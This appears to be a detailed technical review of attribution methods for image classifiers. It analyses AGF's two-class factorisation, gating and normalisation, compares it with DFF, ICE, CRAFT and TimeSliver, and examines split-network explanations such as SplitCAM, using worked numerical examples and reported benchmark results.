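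Yuan and colleagues therefore choose a representative histogram for each region, estimate the weights at every pixel by least squares, and assign the pixel to the region with the largest weight. The method mislabelled 1.1 per cent of the pixels in an image of five textures, with representative windows picked by hand.

AGF uses the same least-squares formula. With only two regions, the foreground has the larger weight exactly when W_f − W_b is positive. In AGF's operator, the sign of this difference therefore labels each position as foreground or background, and its size measures how clearly the position belongs to that region.

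AGF's other source for the idea is *A factorization based active contour model for texture segmentation* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2016). That method also has only two regions, object and background, and uses the two weights to move a curve that separates them. AGF instead takes its initial division from the sign of a relevance map.

In texture segmentation, the weights estimate the share of a window's area that each texture covers, so they should be non-negative and add up to one. They lose this meaning in a neural network, because a unit deep in the network does not average the textures in its patch of the image in proportion to their area, and the sigmoid would distort such an average anyway. One weight in the example is 1.5, which is too large to be a share.

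### A simpler fit than full factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables, one holding patterns and the other their weights. Gur and colleagues describe their operator as a two-class version of NMF. Unlike full NMF, which finds both tables, AGF fixes the patterns by averaging and solves only for the weights.

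*Factorization-Based Texture Segmentation* (Yuan, Wang and Cheriyadat, 2015) describes a fuller version of the factorisation. The method starts from estimated patterns, solves for the weights and sets negative weights to zero, then solves for the patterns and sets their negative entries to zero. It repeats both updates, usually for fewer than ten rounds, with a small penalty to discourage very large values. AGF does only the weight update, once and without the penalty.

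Yuan and colleagues added the non-negativity constraint because the unconstrained solution mislabelled many pixels in an image with seven textures. They found this problem especially severe when there were many patterns, so it should matter less for AGF, which has only two.

However, clipping does not give the best non-negative fit. At positions 3 and 4 in the example, clipping leaves the background weight at 1.5, but the best fit with the foreground weight fixed at zero has a background weight of 1.01. With two patterns, clipping can change the size of an output but not its sign, because if the least-squares solution has one negative weight, the best non-negative solution also sets that weight to zero and keeps the other positive.

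Fixing the patterns also stops them from drifting away from the chosen class. If AGF updated them repeatedly, they would move towards whatever division best reconstructed the layer, which might be sky against ground or light against dark and have no connection to the class.

### Factorising first and scoring afterwards

Several methods learn their patterns from the layer's activations. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applies full NMF to the ReLU activations of one or more images. Deep Feature Factorization (DFF) stacks the activations at every position in all the images into one table and finds a chosen number of patterns, each with a heatmap that shows where it occurs.

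With one pattern, DFF highlighted most of a gymnast's body in a set of photographs. With two, it separated her midsection from her limbs. With three, it also separated her arms from her legs, and with four, it also picked out the beam. DFF also found parts of pyramids and the Taj Mahal, neither of which was among the network's classes.

DFF does not explain a particular class, so its heatmaps do not show whether a pattern supports a given prediction. Collins and colleagues warn that even a single pattern may highlight the background instead of the object. AGF uses the partition map to determine which pattern counts as foreground before the fit begins.

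In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) add the class after the factorisation. They prefer to apply their method, ICE, to the last feature map of a network that averages each channel and then applies one linear layer. A pattern's importance is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the class's weight for that channel. For a pattern of (2, 1) and class weights of (1, −3), the importance is 2 − 3 = −1. The pattern lowers the class score even though it has no negative entries. The sign of a pattern's importance in ICE therefore shows whether the pattern raises or lowers the class score.

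*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also scores patterns afterwards but discards the sign. It collects images that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into crops and applies NMF to the crops' activations. The resulting patterns, called concepts, form a bank for that class. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the bank fixed and finds the best non-negative weights. This is close to AGF's fit, but CRAFT uses more patterns and solves for non-negative weights properly instead of clipping.

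CRAFT measures a concept's importance by multiplying the concept weights by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network. A concept's total Sobol index, which includes its interactions with the other concepts, is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed. If the output were 2u₁ − 2u₂, and the concept weights u₁ and u₂ were both 1 before the multiplication, each concept would have an index of 0.5, although the first raises the output and the second lowers it.

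| Method | Source of the patterns | Where the class score enters | Meaning of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGF's operator | Two averages within one image | In the partition map, before the fit | Foreground or background |
| DFF | NMF of one or more images | Nowhere | No sign |
| ICE | NMF of images from one class | In the class weights, after the fit | Direction of effect |
| CRAFT | NMF of crops predicted as one class | In the Sobol index, after the fit | No sign |

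The order affects how each method handles features that several classes share, such as fur. DFF or CRAFT can treat fur as a separate concept, and a user can then assess its importance. AGF's operator has only two patterns, so it has to mix fur with whatever else lies on the same side of the partition map.

Fel and colleagues found that showing people the concepts helped them predict a classifier's answers on some tasks. Participants learned from example images and explanations. On a husky-or-wolf classifier, those who saw CRAFT's explanations reached 95.5 per cent accuracy in the last of three sessions, compared with 84.1 per cent with Grad-CAM and 62.9 per cent without explanations. But on a task with two species of fox, the CRAFT group reached only 49.4 per cent, while the group without explanations reached 58.8 per cent.

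Fel and colleagues note that finding the best factorisation in full NMF is computationally hard in general and that the solution is usually not unique. AGF's factorisation step has a unique solution as long as its two patterns are not multiples of each other.

### Where the equations are fragile

That condition may be close to failing in practice, because the sigmoid compresses the activations. Gur and colleagues use it as a smooth version of the Heaviside function, which switches from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. But ReLU activations divided by their maximum lie between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid maps this range to values between 0.5 and 0.731, so it hardly acts as a switch.

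Two patterns whose entries all lie in that range must point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns with the same direction, is at least

2 × 0.5 × 0.731 / (0.5² + 0.731²) ≈ 0.93.

This corresponds to an angle of at most 21°. The positions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the example reach this limit, although they were at right angles before the sigmoid.

Real patterns may be much closer together, since one very large activation sets the maximum for the whole layer and pushes the other values towards zero. If the two patterns come from normalised activations of (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the angle between them is 2.8°. Changing one entry of H by 0.01 then changes the difference between the weights by 0.4, compared with 0.04 for patterns from (1, 0) and (0, 1). In texture segmentation, Yuan and colleagues add a penalty to RᵀR, which is a partial remedy. In the five-position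 example, a penalty of 0.1 would keep every sign but reduce the outputs from 1 and −1.5 to about 0.20 and −0.38.

The sigmoid also makes the sign depend on how strong an activation is. Suppose a sixth position has activations of (0.2, 0), a weak copy of the object's pattern, and the two patterns stay as they were. Without the sigmoid, the operator's output there would be 0.2. With the sigmoid, the position's column is (0.55, 0.5), which resembles the flatter background pattern, and the output is −0.10. In this example, any copy below about 27 per cent of full strength is treated as background. The operator can therefore give negative values to weakly activated objects, which it is meant to help.

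This compression affects gradients less because they can be negative. Dividing them by the largest positive value puts no lower limit on them, so the sigmoid can map some entries close to 0. The minimum similarity of 0.93 applies only to activations.

If the partition map is positive everywhere or nowhere, one of the two groups is empty and its average requires division by zero. If the map is unrelated to the content of the picture, the two averages are nearly equal and the outputs can become very large. For example, if the object's pattern makes up 60 per cent of the marked foreground and 50 per cent of the marked background, the formulas above give +5 and −6.

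The averages also use only the map's sign, so a position with a relevance of 0.001 counts as much towards the foreground pattern as one with a relevance of 1. A small shift of the zero point can thus change both patterns, even if it hardly changes the map. The equations do not define how to get one sign per position when relevance also varies by channel. Summing over the channels would be a natural choice, but positive and negative values could then cancel.

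### What activations and gradients each contribute

Gur and colleagues examined the factorised activations and the factorised gradients separately on a photograph that VGG-19 classified as a dog, with "cat" as the class to explain. The factorised activations also highlighted the dog from convolutional layer 5 onward, while the factorised gradients highlighted it less. The activations are the same whichever class is being explained, so only the partition map can make their factorisation specific to the cat.

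Even a perfect partition map may not be enough. Suppose a layer has three channels, for fur, cats' ears and grass, and six positions: one on the cat, one on the dog and four on grass. The map correctly marks only the cat as foreground. Suppose also that a higher fur activation at the dog's position would lower the score for "cat".

| Region | Activations (fur, ears, grass) | Output from activations | Gradients for "cat" | Output from gradients |
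|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1, 0) | +1.00 | (1, 1, 0) | +1.00 |
| Dog | (1, 0, 0) | +0.32 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.52 |
| Grass | (0, 0, 1) | −1.18 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.75 |

The dog's fur fits the cat's pattern better than the background pattern, which is mostly grass, so the activations put the dog in the foreground. The same mechanism recovered the fifth position in the earlier example. The operator cannot distinguish a missed part of the object from another object that resembles it. The gradients separate the two animals because the cat's fur and the dog's fur have opposite effects on the cat score.

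It is less certain whether real layers behave like this, because Gur and colleagues show the effect on one image and do not measure how often the other class appears. They do count the factorised activations among the parts of AGF that suffer from saliency bias, and they give them less weight where the relevance map is low. Factorisation alone therefore does not remove the bias that AGF is meant to correct.

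## Normalising the parts and combining them across layers

Gur and colleagues try to correct the remaining saliency bias when they combine the factorised parts with other maps. AGF works down from the class scores to the image, building each layer's relevance map Φ from the map of the layer above. At a convolutional layer, it uses five components.

| Map | Source | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
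| C | Relevance from above, shared by size of contribution | Yes |
| A | Relevance from above, shared by size of weight | Yes |
| F_x | Factorised activations, negatives removed | No |
| F_∇x | Factorised gradients, negatives removed | No |
| M | Activation–gradient products, negatives removed | No |

C is the main relevance map, and its sign is also the partition map for the factorisation. The other four maps form a correction to C, called the residual.

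### Re-scoring the classes

Before any of this, Gur and colleagues replace the class scores, so that the network's top prediction does not dominate the explanation of another class. If the chosen class t has the score yᵗ, class i gets the adjusted score

yᵗ · exp(−½ · ((yᵢ − yᵗ)/σ)²),

where σ is the largest gap between yᵗ and any other score. A softmax turns the adjusted scores into adjusted probabilities. When yᵗ is positive, the chosen class keeps its score and every other class gets between 61 and 100 per cent of it, with more for classes whose scores were close to yᵗ. The table shows the effect when the chosen class is "cat".

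| Class | Score | Probability | Adjusted score | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0.98 | 4.80 | 0.22 |
| Cat | 6 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 0.72 |
| Car | 0 | 0.00 | 3.64 | 0.07 |

AGF's starting map multiplies each activation entering the last layer by the gradient of the chosen class's adjusted probability. The map's signs therefore show whether a unit raises or lowers the adjusted probability, and its effect on the real probability can be the opposite. If the dog's score rose from 10 to 11, it would be further from the cat's, so its adjusted score would fall to 4.24. The cat's adjusted probability would rise from 0.72 to 0.79, although its real probability would fall. So when another class outranks the chosen one, the formula can count evidence for the leading class as support for the chosen class.

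This cannot happen when the user asks about the top prediction, because every other class then has a lower score, and raising that score brings it closer to yᵗ. A negative yᵗ causes a different problem. If yᵗ is −2, the other classes get adjusted scores between −2 and −1.21, so the chosen class comes last instead of first.

### Two ways of sharing relevance

C divides each upper unit's relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions, and A divides it in proportion to the absolute values of the weights:

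C(i) = Σⱼ [|z(i,j)| / Σₖ |z(k,j)|] · Φ(j)

A(i) = Σⱼ [|w(i,j)| / Σₖ |w(k,j)|] · Φ(j)

As before, z(i,j) is the activation of lower unit i times its weight w(i,j) to upper unit j. Suppose an upper unit has relevance 2, and two lower units have activations of 3 and 1 and weights of 2 and −4. Their contributions are +6 and −4, so C assigns the units relevances of 1.2 and 0.8. A doesn't use the activations and assigns them 0.67 and 1.33.

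A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so A spreads each unit's relevance over its window in fixed proportions regardless of the image's content, producing a blurred map. Gur and colleagues include A because features in the layers near the image, such as edges, are local and carry little information about the class. C follows strong edges closely, and A makes the combined map less sensitive to texture.

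AGF uses C without a residual in every fully connected layer except the one next to the convolutional layers. In that layer, it rearranges the activations and gradients into a grid and uses M alone as the residual.

### The gate

At a convolutional layer the residual is

r = A + F_∇x + (F_x + M) / (1 + exp(−C)).

The fraction 1/(1 + exp(−C)) acts as a gate on F_x and M. It is 0.27 where C is −1, 0.50 where C is 0 and 0.73 where C is 1. Gur and colleagues gate these two maps because both depend directly on the activations and so are subject to saliency bias. They do not gate F_∇x.

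In the earlier example of saliency bias, the activation–gradient product for "cat" was 1.0 on the dog and 0.8 on the cat. If C is −1 on the dog and 1 on the cat, the gate reduces these values to 0.27 and 0.58, so the cat now scores higher than the dog.

The gate is only 2.7 times larger at C = 1 than at C = −1, so the dog would still score higher than the cat if its product were larger by more than that factor. The gate also depends on the absolute size of the relevance values. Dividing a whole map by 100 leaves its pattern unchanged, but the gate then has almost no effect, since it is 0.5025 at C = 0.01 and 0.4975 at C = −0.01. If C has the wrong sign, positive on the dog and negative on the cat, the gate strengthens the bias.

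### Restoring the total

Adding the residual changes the total relevance. To restore it, AGF subtracts the residual's total evenly, a correction it takes from RAP:

Φ = C + r − (Σr / N),

where N is the number of units at which C is not zero. Take three units with C = (2, 1, 0) and a residual of (0.6, 0, 0). N is 2, so the amount to subtract is 0.3.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
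| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C plus residual | 2.6 | 1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Minus 0.3 at non-zero units | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 3 |
| Minus 0.3 at every unit | 2.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

The formula as printed subtracts the 0.3 from every unit, including inactive ones, which breaks the conservation rule it is meant to restore. The error grows with the number of inactive units. If two thirds of a layer's units are zero, the printed version removes three times the residual's total. Nam and colleagues define the shift in RAP as zero for inactive units, and the AGF formula is presumably meant to do the same.

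Even the corrected version fits AGF less well than RAP. Leaving inactive units out of the subtraction is harmless in RAP because they receive no relevance. In AGF, they can receive relevance from the residual, since A doesn't take activations into account. With a residual of (0.6, 0, 0.6), the two active units each lose 0.6 and the inactive one loses nothing. The result is (2, 0.4, 0.6), which gives the inactive third unit more relevance than the active second one.

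### What the signs record

C shares relevance by absolute value, so each share a unit receives has the same sign as the relevance it comes from, whether the unit raises or lowers the sum above it. C can be negative at a unit only if some of the relevance arriving from above was already negative. The negative values must therefore come from the starting map or from one of the shifts.

Only the starting map shows a direction of effect, and that effect is on the adjusted probability. The shifts make a unit negative when it gets too little of the residual. For example, if two active units both have C = 0.2 and the residual is (0.6, 0), adding the residual and subtracting the shift of 0.3 gives 0.5 and −0.1. The second unit can therefore be negative without lowering the class score.

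Direction does have an indirect effect further down. M is zero wherever the products of activation and gradient sum to a negative number, so M adds nothing to the residual at a place that counts against the class, and that place is more likely to end up negative. But M also adds nothing at a place with no effect on the score. A negative value in AGF's final map is therefore best read as Gur and colleagues intend, as a place outside the class region, and covering that place will not necessarily raise the class score.

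### How far the residual answers the rank-one objection

All the shares in C are non-negative. Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of such steps lose the information that separates one class from another. Their proof would apply to AGF if AGF used C alone and met their other conditions. Adding A does not by itself avoid this loss, because A's shares are non-negative too.

Combining A with the shift does slow the loss. In the earlier two-unit example, each layer shrank the gap between the explanations for "cat" and "dog" to 30 per cent of its previous size. Suppose A uses the same shares as C. The cat's relevance of (1, 0) then becomes (0.7, 0.3) in both maps. These add up to (1.4, 0.6), and subtracting the shift of 0.5 from each unit leaves (0.9, 0.1). The same steps turn the dog's relevance of (0, 1) into (0.3, 0.7). The gap at the first unit is now 60 per cent of its original size,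 and after five layers 7.8 per cent would remain instead of 0.2 per cent. But adding the maps doubles every surviving difference equally, so it can't restore details that the chain has already lost.

New information about the class comes from M and F_∇x. AGF computes both at each layer from ordinary gradients. These gradients pass through the signed weights of all the layers above and do not converge in this way, so the theorem does not apply to Φ as a whole. Relevance from the upper layers can still fade as it passes down, but the residual adds new class-specific evidence at each convolutional layer.

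The measurements are consistent with a partial fix for explanations that ignore the class. Gur and colleagues ran their negative perturbation test on explanations of the predicted class and then of the true class. A method that ignores the class should score about the same both times. RAP scored 38.7 in both tests. AGF rose from 38.9 to 40.0, and Grad-CAM, which has no relevance chain, rose slightly more, from 37.8 to 39.4.

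Sixt and colleagues' test with two random sets of relevance values would need to be changed for AGF, because M does not depend on those values. Both runs would share the same M and so look alike for a reason unrelated to convergence.

### Comparing normalisations

AGF adds maps that have no common unit of measurement, so Gur and colleagues divide the activations, the gradients and M each by its own maximum. This also means they don't have to tune a weight for each part. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) shows that when several explanation methods' maps are averaged without normalisation, PolyCAM's large values dominate SmoothGrad's small ones.

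The choice of normalisation can change what a sign means. The table shows four common normalisations applied to a map with the values 8, 4 and −1.

| Normalisation | Result | New value of an original zero | Positive total to negative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the largest absolute value | 1, 0.5, −0.125 | 0 | 12 to 1, as before |
| Divide each part by its own maximum | 1, 0.5, −1 | 0 | 1.5 to 1 |
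| Min–max | 1, 0.56, 0 | 0.11 | No negative part |
| Match the sums of the parts | 0.67, 0.33, −1 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

Dividing by the largest absolute value is the safest choice for a map whose signs show direction of effect, because it preserves the zero point and the balance between the parts. Dividing each part by its own maximum keeps every sign but makes a weak negative value look as strong as the largest positive one. Min–max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, removes the signs, so negative evidence appears as low values that can be mistaken for "no effect".

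A z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.18, 0.09 and −1.27. A value that was originally zero becomes −1.00. The new sign shows whether a value is above or below average, so the map now shows relative importance instead of direction.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, normalise each map by dividing it by the square root of its second moment, the mean of the squared values. This turns 8, 4 and −1 into 1.54, 0.77 and −0.19, and leaves zero unchanged. They also mention an earlier finding that integrated gradients failed the sanity check with random weights when researchers compared absolute values but passed when they kept the signs.

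Matching the sums has a stronger effect in CLRP than in the table, because CLRP's two maps overlap. Suppose the map for "zebra" is (6, 3, 1) and the map for "non-zebra" is (2, 2, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, 1, 0). If we first double the second map so that both add up to 10, the result is (2, −1, −1), and the second pixel changes from supporting "zebra" to opposing it.

The original CLRP of Gu and colleagues needs no rescaling because both its maps start with the same total. Gur and colleagues' version starts the second map from the other classes' own scores, so it needs explicit rescaling. According to *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, balancing the totals stops the other classes from overpowering the target. The drawback is that the difference between the maps then sums to zero, however strong the evidence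 for "zebra" is.

AGF's own normalisation divides by the maximum rather than the largest absolute value. The two are equal for values such as 8, 4 and −1. But if every value is negative, dividing by the maximum reverses all the signs. The values −8, −4 and −1 become 8, 4 and 1, so the strongest evidence against the class becomes the strongest evidence for it. This can only happen with the gradients, because ReLU activations and M are never negative, and a whole layer of negative gradients must be rare.

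A more common drawback of scaling each map to a fixed peak is that weak evidence looks like strong evidence. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) measured this for min–max scaling on maps that show where a concept appears in a picture. The method normally takes its upper and lower limits from example images with and without the concept. When each map used its own minimum and maximum instead, the activation on images without the concept rose from 0.0001 to 0.44 for one synthetic tag and from 0.0003 to 0.27 for another. AGF's M likewise reaches 1 in every layer where any position has a positive value, even if there is almost no evidence for the class.

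### Separate maxima in TimeSliver

*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) uses separate maxima in a classifier for time series, such as recordings of brain activity during sleep. The network is designed so that its score can easily be divided among stretches of time. It cuts the series into short overlapping segments and describes each segment k in two ways. Z(k,i) is the share of the segment's time steps whose values fall into range i, and Q(k,j) is a learned feature. The network multiplies Z(k,i) by Q(k,j), adds up the products over all segments and applies one linear layer to the sums.

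For each pair i and j, the gradient shows whether a larger total raises or lowers the class score. TimeSliver uses this to sort the products Z(k,i) · Q(k,j) into those that support the class and those that oppose it. It divides each product by the largest in its group and multiplies the result by the size of the gradient. Summing over all pairs gives each segment a positive score and a separate negative score.

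If the products for one pair were 8, 4 and −1 and the gradient were 1, the positive scores would be 1, 0.5 and 0, and the negative scores 0, 0 and 1. The sign still shows the direction of the effect, but a user can compare sizes only within one set of scores.

The scaling also breaks completeness, the property that the scores add up to the class score. Pandey and colleagues prove completeness only without the scaling, and only for inputs whose segments all point the same way. Their formulas also imply that, without the scaling, the positive scores minus the negative ones add up to the class score for mixed inputs, provided the last layer has no bias.

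They tested the parts of this procedure on four artificial datasets where they knew which time points mattered. A score of 1 means the method ranked all of those time points above the rest.

| Version | FreqSum | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs separated, with scaling | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Signs separated, no scaling | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Signs not separated | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

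Separating the signs made a large difference on two datasets, though the scores without separation varied widely there. Separation probably helps because supporting and opposing products at the same time point cancel when added, as positive and negative relevance do under the αβ rule. Scaling added at most 0.03.

Pandey and colleagues also checked the negative scores on real recordings by masking the 2 per cent of time points where those scores were highest. On the brain recordings, the score of the predicted class rose by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients, the next best method. It fell by 0.07 on animal sounds and rose by only 0.02 on machine-fault data. They conclude that most of the animal sounds and machine recordings contain no negative evidence. That is plausible, but it cannot be seen in the scores when the positive and negative parts are each divided by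 their own maximum, because the largest opposing product becomes 1 however small it is.

### The ablation

Gur and colleagues removed AGF's parts one at a time and repeated the negative perturbation test on VGG-19, using explanations of the predicted class. A larger area under the curve is better.

| Version | Area | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.9 | – |
| C alone | 38.2 | −0.7 |
| Without A | 34.6 | −4.3 |
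| Without F_x | 37.5 | −1.4 |
| Without F_∇x | 37.1 | −1.8 |
| Without M | 37.2 | −1.7 |
| Without the gate | 37.5 | −1.4 |
| Grad-CAM as the residual | 37.1 | −1.8 |

Removing the whole residual lowers performance by 0.7 points, less than removing any single part of it. The losses from removing A, F_x, F_∇x and M separately add up to 9.2 points. The parts of the method interact, much as features do in a class score, so removing them one at a time does not measure how much each contributes on its own.

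Gur and colleagues report that a partial residual hurts but do not explain why. The shift offers one explanation of how a residual can help as a whole even though each part alone does harm. Suppose two units on the object and one on the background have C = (1, 0.8, 0.5). The maps based on activations add (0.6, 0, 0.6), because the background is strongly active, and the factorised gradients add (0.3, 0.6, 0). With both, the shift is 0.7 and the result is (1.2, 0.7, 0.4), which ranks both object units above the background. Without the gradients, the shift is 0.4 and the result is (1.2, 0.4, 0.7), so the background outranks one of the two object units, although C alone had the order right.

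Mistakes of this kind can also build up, since each layer's Φ produces the next layer's C, and the sign of C determines both factorised parts. A may matter most because it is the only part of the residual that can be negative. Without it, the residual can give some places smaller values than others, but no negative ones.

Some of the losses may simply come from weighting the maps differently. Where C is close to zero, the gate is about one half, so removing it roughly doubles F_x and M. Replacing the gate with a constant factor of 0.5 would have tested whether it helps by distinguishing between locations or only by scaling down these two maps.

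The test is also a poor measure of saliency bias, which the gate and the factorisation are meant to correct. The predicted class usually belongs to the most strongly activated object, so a bias towards strong activations barely harms its explanation. Here, C alone comes within 0.7 points of the full method, and RAP within 0.2. An ablation that explains the less prominent object in pictures of two objects would test the residual more fairly.

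## Splitting the network into two positive streams

*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) rewrites a trained ReLU network f as the difference g − h of two streams whose weights are all non-negative, and then explains the prediction from the streams. The network needs no retraining, and its predictions stay the same. AGF instead divides activations and gradients that an ordinary network has already computed.

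Splitting the network into two positive streams is meant to avoid cancellation. In an ordinary unit, contributions of +6 and −4 leave only their sum, 2. A network with non-negative weights is monotone, meaning that raising an activation never lowers one in a later layer, so contributions can't cancel. A single monotone network can't represent a score that falls when a feature appears, but the difference between two can.

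### The layer equations

The split rests on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

Let W be a layer's weights. P holds the positive weights and N the sizes of the negative ones, so W = P − N and neither contains a negative number. Every unit now has two values, u in the positive stream and v in the negative stream, and its ordinary activation is u − v. The next layer first computes

s = P·u + N·v

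t = N·u + P·v,

and its units then take the values u = max(s, t) and v = t. A negative weight therefore moves a value from one stream to the other instead of subtracting it. Since s − t is the ordinary weighted sum, the identity guarantees that u − v is the ordinary activation.

Take two units that receive the inputs 3 and 1, with v = 0 for both inputs. Unit A has weights of 2 and −4, and unit B has weights of 2 and −8.

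| | Contributions | Ordinary activation | s | t | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | +6, −4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Unit B | +6, −8 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Unit B is off, so in the ordinary network it looks the same as a unit that received nothing. In the split network, both its streams carry 8, but this is only the size of its negative contribution. Both would still carry 8 if B's positive contribution had been 1 instead of 6.

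The streams are monotone and also convex, meaning that a stream's value halfway between two inputs is never above the average of its values at those inputs. Weighted sums with non-negative weights and maximums both preserve this property. Researchers in optimisation had used such splits into differences of convex functions before. *Trusting SVM for Piecewise Linear CNNs* (2016) uses the same identity to build two intertwined convex networks for training a classifier, and *CDiNN* (2021) proposes networks designed as such a difference from the start.

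### One network, many splits

The same network has many valid splits, because adding any amount to both u and v leaves u − v unchanged. Biases can also be split in different ways. Zimmermann and Loho add a positive bias to s and the size of a negative bias to t, whereas *DCEmbed* (2026) adds every bias to s. If unit A had a bias of −3, it would be off, and its streams would both equal 7 under the first convention and 4 under the second.

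*Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (2024) studies the set of possible splits and proves that the simplest ones, measured by their number of linear pieces, lie at its corners. Zimmermann and Loho's layer-by-layer method does not search for these, and they list the best choice of split as an open question in their conference slides. Because more than one split is possible, the size of a stream's value has no fixed meaning, but an explanation that uses u directly depends on that size.

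### Keeping the numbers small

Without subtraction, the streams grow very quickly. Suppose a unit in the next layer has a weight of −1 from unit A and 3 from unit B. Its ordinary sum is −1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = −2. In the split network, s = 3 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 28 and t = 1 × 6 + 3 × 8 = 30, so both streams are about 30 after two layers. In the late layers of VGG16, Zimmermann and Loho found stream values of around 10¹⁸ and numerical errors of around 10⁹.

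They describe two remedies for activations. Shifting subtracts the same amount from u and v, which leaves their difference and the gradients unchanged. Scaling, which their main experiments use, multiplies all of a layer's stream values by 0.1 whenever any of them exceeds 10 in magnitude, then adjusts each pair so its difference matches the ordinary activation.

Gradients explode too. The sensitivity of g to a unit's u or v is the rate at which g changes with that value. For a given unit and class, the two sensitivities add up to the same number for every image. This number is the product of the absolute weights along each path from the unit up to the class score, summed over all paths. To counter the explosion, Zimmermann and Loho subtract α times this sum from both sensitivities at every layer, working down from the score.

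The table shows the sensitivity of g to the u value of each input, when unit A or unit B is itself the output.

| Unit and weight | Ordinary gradient | α = 0.5 | α = 0.4 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (on), 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 2 |
| A (on), −4 | −4 | −2 | −1.92 | 0 |
| B (off), 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| B (off), −8 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 8 |

At α = 0.5 the method returns half the ordinary gradient, so the split adds no information. At α = 0 it returns the raw stream gradient, which is never negative. Values between 0 and 0.5 give mostly the ordinary gradient plus a contribution from the inactive units.

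The signs in B's rows are the reverse of the weights' signs. The input with weight −8 gets +0.96 because it keeps the unit off, which raises the amount that both streams carry. The signs also don't depend on whether unit B supports the class. Since u and v are equal when a unit is off, only the sum of the two sensitivities matters, and that sum is computed from absolute weights. B would contribute exactly the same to the map if the layers above subtracted its output instead of adding it, so a positive value from an inactive unit is not evidence for the class.

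The gradients of g and h share this contribution from inactive units and differ only by the ordinary gradient. Zimmermann and Loho remark that maps drawn from the two streams look very similar, as one would expect when the shared part is large.

### SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP

SplitCAM multiplies activations by gradients and adds up the channels. It has two main forms. With δᵤ and δᵥ for the shifted sensitivities of g to u and v, they are

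Σ_c δᵤ(c,i) · u(c,i)

Σ_c ½ · (δᵤ(c,i) − δᵥ(c,i)) · x(c,i),

where x is the ordinary activation. The first form can give a value to a unit that is off. The second gives it zero, since x is zero there, and inactive units affect the map only by way of the gradients from higher layers. Similar forms exist for v and for h.

Zimmermann and Loho present SplitCAM as an extension of LayerCAM without the final ReLU. But the formula they print for LayerCAM keeps negative gradients, so it is the formula for HiResCAM. At α = 0.5, the second form of SplitCAM equals half the HiResCAM map before its ReLU.

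SplitGrad leaves out the activations and averages the shifted sensitivities over the channels.

SplitLRP treats the two streams as one larger network and passes relevance backward from the class's value in the positive stream, using the ε rule. It produces one relevance map for u and another for v. Zimmermann and Loho's intuition, which they do not test, is that the first map highlights evidence for the prediction and the second highlights evidence against it. They also report the difference between the two maps.

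SplitLRP is likely to lose information about the class, as the z⁺ rule does, because with no negative weights the ε rule passes down only non-negative shares. As a sanity check, Zimmermann and Loho randomized the weights in the last three layers of VGG16. SplitLRP ranked the pixels almost exactly as before, with a rank correlation of at least 0.999 between the old and new maps. They attribute this to the growth of the gradients in the split network, and the loss of class information described by Sixt and colleagues would have the same effect.

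SplitCAM and SplitGrad did much better. On a score of visual similarity, both methods changed substantially more than every baseline. Zimmermann and Loho state this as a general result, but it doesn't hold on their other two measures. Rank correlations for the SplitCAM maps ranged from 0.10 to 0.73, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients. At one middle layer, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.4 raised SplitCAM's correlation from 0.10 to 0.39. This fits the algebra, since the contribution from inactive units doesn't depend on the signs of the weights above them.

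### Results on photographs

Zimmermann and Loho tested the methods on VGG16 and ResNet18 with ImageNet-S-50, a set of photographs from 50 ImageNet classes with object outlines. They used 50 images to choose settings and 566 others for the final test. The pointing game counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object. Localisation is the share of attribution inside the outline. Pixel flipping measures how much the class score falls when the top-ranked 20 per cent of pixels are removed, so higher is better. Maximum sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, and lower is better.

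| Method on VGG16 | Layer | Pointing game | Localisation | Pixel flipping | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, first form | 26 | 0.938 | 0.635 | 1.590 | 0.456 |
| SplitCAM, second form | 12 | 0.912 | 0.651 | 1.794 | 0.389 |
| SplitCAM, second form | 14 | 0.836 | 0.563 | 2.404 | 1.012 |
| SplitGrad | 12 | 0.883 | 0.635 | 1.756 | 0.651 |
| SplitLRP | 26 | 0.871 | 0.588 | 1.473 | 0.282 |
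| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0.887 | 0.614 | 2.091 | 0.375 |
| LayerCAM | 14 | 0.798 | 0.576 | 2.474 | 2.656 |
| Random map | – | 0.458 | 0.425 | 1.585 | – |

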